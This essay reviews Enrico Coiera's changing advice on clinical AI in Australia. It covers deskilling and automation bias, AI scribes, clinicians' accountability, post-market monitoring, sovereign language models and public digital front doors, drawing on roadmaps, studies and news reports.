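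The comparison with calculators works for arithmetic because calculators are almost never wrong. When a polyp detector misses a growth, the picture looks normal, and a doctor who can't find growths alone can't tell that it missed one. So doctors can safely give up a skill only if they no longer need it to catch the machine's mistakes or to work when it breaks down. Van de Sande and colleagues accept a similar condition, since they say that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions don't preserve the abilities needed for those situations.

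They propose scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and auditing doctors' results with and without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* adds surprise breaks from AI and regular tests of clinicians' unaided performance. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already gives such tests to the people who grade its images. These ideas come mostly from aviation, where pilots keep up their manual flying skills by practising on easy flights.

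But practising without AI puts real patients at risk. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is right, clinicians will miss some growths on AI-off days that the software would have found. Simulation avoids this risk and seems the better choice wherever a convincing simulator exists.

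Trainees may need protection more than experienced doctors do, because they can't fall back on a skill they never had. The gastroenterologist Tyler Berzin calls this "never-skilling" in a *Lancet* article that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) excerpts. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests withholding AI from trainees until they have basic competence. But keeping old skills may not be enough. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that molecular testing is splitting familiar diseases into new groups that need different treatment. A doctor could pass every test taken without AI and still be an expert in disease categories that no longer determine treatment.

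### Digital scribes and the thinking in a note

According to *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, doctors spend up to two hours on electronic records for every hour they spend with patients. If AI took over one of their tasks, most would probably want it to be record-keeping.

In *The digital scribe*, Coiera, Kocaballi and colleagues (2018) predicted that software would take over clinical record-keeping in three stages. At first, the clinician writes the record with the help of dictation and templates. Next, the software listens to the consultation and drafts a summary, which the clinician corrects. Finally, the software keeps the record by itself and refers only exceptions to a person. The second stage is a much bigger technical step than dictation because the software has to identify which parts of a conversation matter. Scribes that draft summaries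 from consultations are now common.

The paper also predicted that clinicians would be tempted to sign drafts without checking them, and that records would get longer and take more time to review. Later evidence supports the second prediction. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a review of six studies in which clinicians reported spending less time on records while the notes grew longer. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* suggests that scribes may partly shift the work from writing to checking.

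Evidence on the first prediction is harder to interpret. A June 2026 commentary in Medical Economics describes a pilot in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without edits. Those clinicians may have read the notes carefully and found nothing to change. But if about 5% of notes have serious errors, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such note a day, and it would look much like the other 19.

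If doctors think by writing, even a perfectly accurate AI scribe could do harm. In their July 2026 policy roadmap, Coiera and colleagues warn that AI may disrupt the sense-making that clinicians do while writing notes, and recommend training to protect the quality of decisions. A clinician in the interview study *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said that writing the note sometimes brings an insight about the patient that hadn't come to mind in the room. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that some clinicians don't recognise their own notes.

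These are clinicians' impressions, and they don't show that anyone's diagnoses have become worse. Doctors don't always think hard when they write their own notes, either. Coiera noted in 2019 that they often copy and paste old text into electronic records. Another clinician in the interview study used to write notes at night after putting a child to bed, and was glad to edit a draft instead. Scribes may well make doctors miss an occasional insight but also spare them exhaustion, which causes mistakes too.

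*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* recommends that scribes ask doctors to confirm or refine the key assessments instead of filling them in. Refining would help, but automation bias makes confirming an ineffective check. A scribe that recorded what the patient said and left the assessment blank would probably be safer. The doctor would then have to write the few sentences that need the most thought, and the software would still save most of the typing.

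### A harder workload in screening

The roadmap includes a related warning about screening. If software discards the obviously normal mammograms, a greater proportion of the images that human readers see will show disease. Coiera and colleagues expect readers to have less work overall but think the change could affect their stress and burnout.

If 1,000 mammograms include eight cancers and the software correctly discards 600 normal ones, the readers are left with 400 images, of which 2% show cancer instead of 0.8%. They also lose the easy images that used to give them a rest. A radiologist paid per image would lose 60% of the income from this work, and the remaining images would take longer than average to read. The payment problem from Coiera's 2019 essay would therefore come with a harder workload. The warning is plausible but untested, since the roadmap has no measurements of burnout and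 readers might stay more alert if they found cancer more often.

### Can clinicians fairly answer for a machine's advice?

McBeth reported that Coiera, in his 2019 talk in Auckland, described a GP who prescribed a lethal cocktail of drugs and then argued that the "computer didn't tell me not to do it". This is a poor defence for an error of omission, because doctors are responsible for knowing whether the drugs they prescribe are dangerous together, and they can look it up in a minute or so. The software was a second check, and the lack of a warning didn't excuse the GP from checking the drugs first.

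The defence gets stronger as the advice gets harder to check. A radiologist can't look up whether a neural network was right to classify a particular scan as normal. She can read the scan again herself, but if the network is more accurate than she is, most of their disagreements will be her mistakes. If she overrules it and is wrong, she will have to explain why she rejected the output of a more accurate system. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University whom Science Media Centre also quotes, suggests that doctors could see agreeing with the AI as the less risky choice. Holding clinicians responsible for every outcome could therefore encourage the automation bias that their oversight is supposed to prevent.

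Coiera takes the narrower view that people should own the ethical decisions. This is sensible for a decision such as whether to stop treating a dying patient, because a doctor can find out what the patient wants without understanding a neural network. But software settings involve ethical decisions too. The thyroid network's alarm threshold, for example, traded missed cancers against false alarms. A person should certainly own that choice, but that person will usually work for the developer or the hospital, and the doctor who reads the result may never learn that anyone made a choice.

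Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that, in its new framework, the American Medical Association insists doctors must remain central to patient care. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes a "digital copilot" that leaves the clinician in command, but argues that developers, safety engineers and health care organisations must share accountability. Sharing it is fairer than holding clinicians responsible for everything, and fills a gap in Coiera's brief remarks, which don't say who is responsible for decisions other than ethical ones.

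The comparison with pilots also shows how much support a person needs before it is fair to hold them accountable. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system in crosswinds above its stated limit. European rules require pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing have a clear procedure for reducing it step by step until they are flying by hand. Doctors who use a language model seldom have anything comparable, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* treats as an open question whether engineers can give generative AI such clear limits.

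Until they can, a reasonable standard is to hold clinicians responsible for mistakes they could have caught with the time and information they had. By that standard, the GP is at fault. A radiologist is mostly not at fault if she has forty seconds for each scan and follows a network that is usually right when they disagree. Whoever allowed her only forty seconds should bear the rest of the responsibility.

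## How should health systems adopt AI, and how has his advice changed?

In 2019, McBeth reported, Coiera said AI was already affecting "the business models of healthcare" as well as its quality. His example was Babylon Health, a service that drew young, healthy Londoners away from their general practitioners (GPs). He also mentioned reports that Babylon had missed signs of serious illness.

Coiera was right about who joined Babylon. Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues drew on an independent evaluation they had worked on for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (2020). Of Babylon's NHS patients, 94% were under 45 and 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% over 70 at an average English practice. Babylon's patients also had fewer long-term illnesses than other people of their age and sex.

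This hurts patients' old practices because the NHS payment formula adjusts for patients' age and sex and the health of the area, but not effectively for how ill each patient is. A practice gets about the same for a healthy 30-year-old as for a neighbour of the same age and sex with diabetes. If only the healthy one leaves, the practice loses that payment but keeps the patient who needs more care.

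But AI seems to have had less to do with it than Coiera suggested. Babylon offered an automated symptom checker, but its main attraction was a phone or video call with a human GP, usually within two hours. Its patients also consulted doctors more often than other people their age, so they may not have been so cheap to treat. The example is better evidence about payment rules than about AI. Any convenient new service can take healthy patients under such a formula, and a health system that wants to prevent this has to change the formula.

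### The 2023 pause

Coiera, the computer scientist Karin Verspoor and David Hansen of CSIRO, the national science agency, wrote about ChatGPT in *We need to chat about artificial intelligence* (*Medical Journal of Australia*, August 2023). They worried most about unforeseen consequences. Social media had seemed harmless at first but later helped to create a global antivaccination movement. Language models might let someone flood the public with false messages during a pandemic, causing panic and overwhelming health services. Wrong information from chatbots could also delay patients in seeking care.

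They called for urgent national engagement, not a halt, and thought it would be foolish to treat the limits of 2023's models as permanent. They also wanted "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning the capability to produce or modify AI in Australia. They expected that without it, paying others to adapt clinical AI to Australian patients and services would become a huge financial burden.

Coiera called for a pause when speaking to reporters and his university. In Macquarie University's *Australia must benefit from AI in healthcare*, he specified "non-medical grade AI in clinical practice", meaning general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which nobody had designed or tested for patient care. His proposal excluded AI in medical devices, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator of medicines and devices, already assessed.

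He explained his reasons in Rheumatology Republic's *We're not ready to use AI in healthcare*. Doctors who typed patients' details into ChatGPT were sending them to an overseas server. Nobody knew whether its answers were safe either. Doctors would usually ignore a wrong answer, but he expected one would eventually harm a patient. He wanted the pause to last until both problems had "clear remedies", and stressed that he wasn't telling people never to use the technology.

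In November 2023 the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare published the second version of its roadmap, *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, with 16 recommendations in five areas. One was to urgently tell clinicians to be cautious with untested generative AI, even for writing notes. This was reasonable advice, but few clinicians seem to have followed it. Pulse+IT, a digital health news service, observed that general practice was taking to generative AI "like a duck to water". In a later poll reported in newsGP's *Little oversight*, 40% of readers said they regularly used AI scribes.

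A year after that roadmap, Coiera asked for action to follow a long round of consultation. The Medical Republic's *AI in health* reports what he said at a Melbourne conference in November 2024. He was delighted that the national regulator of health professionals had adopted a shared code for using AI, and that several professions had written their own, mostly about scribes. But he had no results to report for consumers, and accreditation did not require hospitals to follow their new guidelines. His team estimated that AI received less than 1% of research spending, and he knew of no compelling study of digital scribes "one way or the other".

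### "Don't Walk. Run."

The third roadmap appeared in July 2026. In late 2025, more than 96 organisations answered a survey about priorities, and the alliance then tested draft recommendations on 38 people from 20 government agencies and peak bodies, which represent groups such as doctors and patients. The roadmap makes 28 recommendations in eight areas: leadership, governance, sovereign capabilities, adoption, workforce, consumers, industry, and research. The consultation was broad, but it included companies and researchers who would benefit from some of the recommendations, such as financial help for local industry and new research centres. Coiera had an interest too, having declared in 2023 that he was a shareholder and board member of Evidentli, a digital health company.

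Coiera and colleagues argue for speed because the industry is growing faster than Australia's ability to ensure its products are safe and effective. A few huge international companies want to be the first place people go about their health. If governments move at their usual pace, patients will get used to these services before anyone decides what rules should apply. The alliance had hoped for a fully funded national plan by 2025, but by mid-2026 Australia still had no coordinated approach.

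In *Don’t walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare*, Coiera (2026) describes running mostly as preparation, which means quickly putting governance, workforce skills, consumer engagement and research in place. At the launch, he rejected Silicon Valley's motto of moving fast and breaking things "because the things you break tend to be people", according to The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming ‘hostage to geopolitics’ over healthcare AI*.

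But the roadmap is about using more AI as well as governing it. It includes "beacon" sites, where health services would put complete AI services into routine care instead of running another pilot. Each site would need a funded evaluation of its costs and of patients' health. This is sensible because a service that spreads before anyone measures its effects is hard to withdraw.

### Checking AI after its release

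Under the roadmap, every hospital or clinic that uses AI in patient care would need a system for choosing it, introducing it and monitoring the results. Independent reviewers would inspect that system, perhaps as part of ordinary accreditation. This puts more responsibility on the buyer, who can see how a product works with its own patients (the last-mile problem). But a practice with three GPs would struggle to evaluate a language model, so Coiera and colleagues also want national tools and advice on what to buy.

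Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2024) argue in *AI as an ecosystem* that regulation should change too, with evaluation relying less on tests before release and more on surveillance in real use. Regulators now use a model that is more than 30 years old, in which they certify a product once because they expect it to do one predictable job. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can change it after approval.

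Trials can miss rare but dangerous errors. If an AI scribe recorded a dangerously wrong dose in one of every 10,000 consultations, a trial of 1,000 consultations would have about a 90% chance of finding no such error. Testers would need about 30,000 consultations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but 1,500 doctors with 20 patients each would complete that many in a day.

Someone still has to notice and report errors made by AI. Each Australian state collects its own safety incident reports, manufacturers report to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), and primary care has no formal system. Coiera and colleagues want to connect these reporting systems, and they expect that generative AI will soon require real-time monitoring of patient records and electronic prescriptions. Such monitoring could catch an impossible dose, but it would probably miss a plausible symptom in an AI-drafted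 note that the patient never mentioned. A doctor who signs drafts without reading them would miss it too.

Scribes also show how a new feature can change a product's classification. The TGA doesn't count a scribe as a medical device if it only produces notes, summaries or letters, according to newsGP. If its supplier adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, it may become one. Scribes were already common by August 2026. That month, after a year-long review, the TGA said it would begin compliance action against suppliers whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

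Training is supposed to help clinicians use these tools safely. The roadmap would make AI part of clinical education and create a national programme for chief AI officers. *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey by the scribe company Heidi in which 86% of 772 Australian clinicians said they used AI daily or several times a week, and 85% said they used it without formal guidance. Heidi's respondents probably like AI more than most clinicians do, so the first figure may be too high. The second is surprising because two years earlier Coiera had praised several professions for writing guidance. Perhaps many clinicians haven't read it, or it doesn't tell them what to do with the product they use.

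### Should Australia control its own models?

Coiera makes two arguments for national control. The much weaker one is that foreign models don't suit Australia. In The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert*, he points out that a chatbot using American guidelines would give a parent different childhood vaccination advice from one using Australian guidelines. This shows the need for localisation, which means adjusting AI to local patients and services. But a hospital can give an American model the Australian guidelines without owning the model. Coiera accepts that foreign models can be localised, and says it would take a lot of work and money.

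His better argument is that a foreign government could cut off access to language models. If Australia builds them into its health and aged care services and a dispute abroad shuts them down, he asks, "do we have a backup?" He compares this to the first year of the Covid pandemic, when Australia couldn't make its own vaccines and struggled to secure them.

Something like this had just happened. DW reported that the United States ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, then lifted the restriction about three weeks later. Losing access for three weeks would inconvenience a researcher, but it could endanger people who call a telephone line that uses AI to decide who needs an ambulance.

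The main objection is that control is expensive and may produce a worse model. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* notes that France, Japan, South Korea and others have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, thinks even A$5 billion would buy Australia "sub-frontier capability at best". Importing a model is cheaper while access is open, and a local one would be too far behind to replace it if access closed. She would rather have Australia negotiate guaranteed access, using assets such as its critical minerals.

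Coiera suggests adapting an open-source model or making a deal with an international company to run its technology under Australian control. He isn't asking for a frontier model. The alliance's recommendation also allows industry to develop the models. Merchant herself says that holding a downloaded copy of a model gives some protection against a sudden cut-off, though she warns that it lags behind frontier models and falls further behind without updates.

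Her argument is also much stronger for defence than for health care. In a cyberattack, a model that is a year behind may be useless against an attacker with a better one. An aged care helpline has no such opponent, and a slightly older model could still book appointments and explain who qualifies for help. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* argues more generally that having a model under national control would make a cut-off inconvenient rather than incapacitating.

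Requiring doctors to use a local model every day would be a mistake, because a weaker model could lead to deaths when a diagnosis is difficult. A sensible compromise is to use the best model available and keep a local one tested and ready for essential services. That still costs money, and the backup has to be good enough for staff to switch to it safely.

### The digital front door

A digital front door is an AI service that is a patient's first contact with health care. The alliance wants public ones built into services such as the 1800 Medicare helpline and My Aged Care, the government's entry point for aged care. They could direct people to emergency care, book consultations and answer questions using reliable sources. Coiera said at the launch that ChatGPT alone answers 230 million health questions a week by OpenAI's estimate, which means many patients already have something like a digital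 front door.

He was sceptical of companies that say their products only explain health information and don't diagnose. "If it walks like a duck, it probably is a duck," he said. By the same test, a public service that decides whether someone needs an ambulance is making a clinical decision, and it should meet the same standard as a private service.

In Salisbury and colleagues' survey, 47% of Babylon's patients said they used it more often than their previous practice, and 8% said less often. That is good if they had been going without care, but it could also fill doctors' time with minor complaints. Salisbury and colleagues also warn that requiring people to use a digital service before they can see a doctor may favour those with the fewest needs. The roadmap includes support for people with disabilities and those who speak other languages, but a public front door should also let anyone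 skip the AI and reach a person.

### Do "pause" and "run" conflict?

Coiera's calls to pause and to "run" conflict less than they seem to. The pause applied to clinicians' use of general-purpose AI that nobody had tested for medicine, while "run" is addressed to a whole country that has been slow to organise itself. He held both views in 2023. Three months after asking for the pause, he said Australia "needs to move fast to safeguard patients", according to Hospital + Healthcare's *AI.Care 2023* (2023).

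Coiera's advice on generative AI has changed. In 2023 he said that AI without rigorous testing wasn't fit for use with patients, and the alliance urged caution even in using it to write notes. In 2026 the alliance describes AI scribes as a good fit for general practice. It asks health organisations to "preferentially" adopt products that meet standards such as device approval, which is weaker than requiring those standards.

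The conditions for ending the pause are only partly met. Regulators and professional bodies have issued a lot of advice, but general-purpose chatbots are still in a regulatory "grey zone", and Coiera and colleagues still object to sending patients' data to overseas servers. The evidence on scribes is also thin. *Regulating the drafting fiction* cites two recent reviews; one found eight eligible intervention studies, and the other found six studies of real-world use. The pause seems to have ended mainly because clinicians ignored it. Once most clinicians use a technology, asking them to stop until someone tests it is probably futile, and monitoring what they do with it becomes more useful.

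The models also improved greatly, so health systems lose more by waiting. Pickett, Woodrow and Robson (2025), in *Are we at the point where not using AI in medicine poses a risk?*, argue that as AI tools prove reliable, refusing to use them could become a hazard. They expect this to happen soonest in fields that depend on recognising images, such as radiology and dermatology. All three work for Avant, which insures doctors and sells an AI scribe, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

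Their argument is sound where trials show a benefit to patients. If software helps doctors find more precancerous growths during a colonoscopy, a clinic that refuses to buy it should have to explain why. The argument is much weaker for AI scribes, because a doctor who types her own notes may lose an hour of her evening without putting any patient at risk. Coiera and colleagues list a clinician's failure to use AI "when it is the standard" among the issues that ethical guidelines still have to address.

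Coiera still worries about clinicians relying too much on AI. In his August 2026 article he warns of automation bias and deskilling, and thinks deskilling may be an even greater risk for students and trainees. The alliance's roadmap mentions neither by name, though its warning about note-writing is related. He also still wants evidence, clear standards and proper oversight for the tools clinicians use, but he no longer asks clinicians to wait until all of these are in place.
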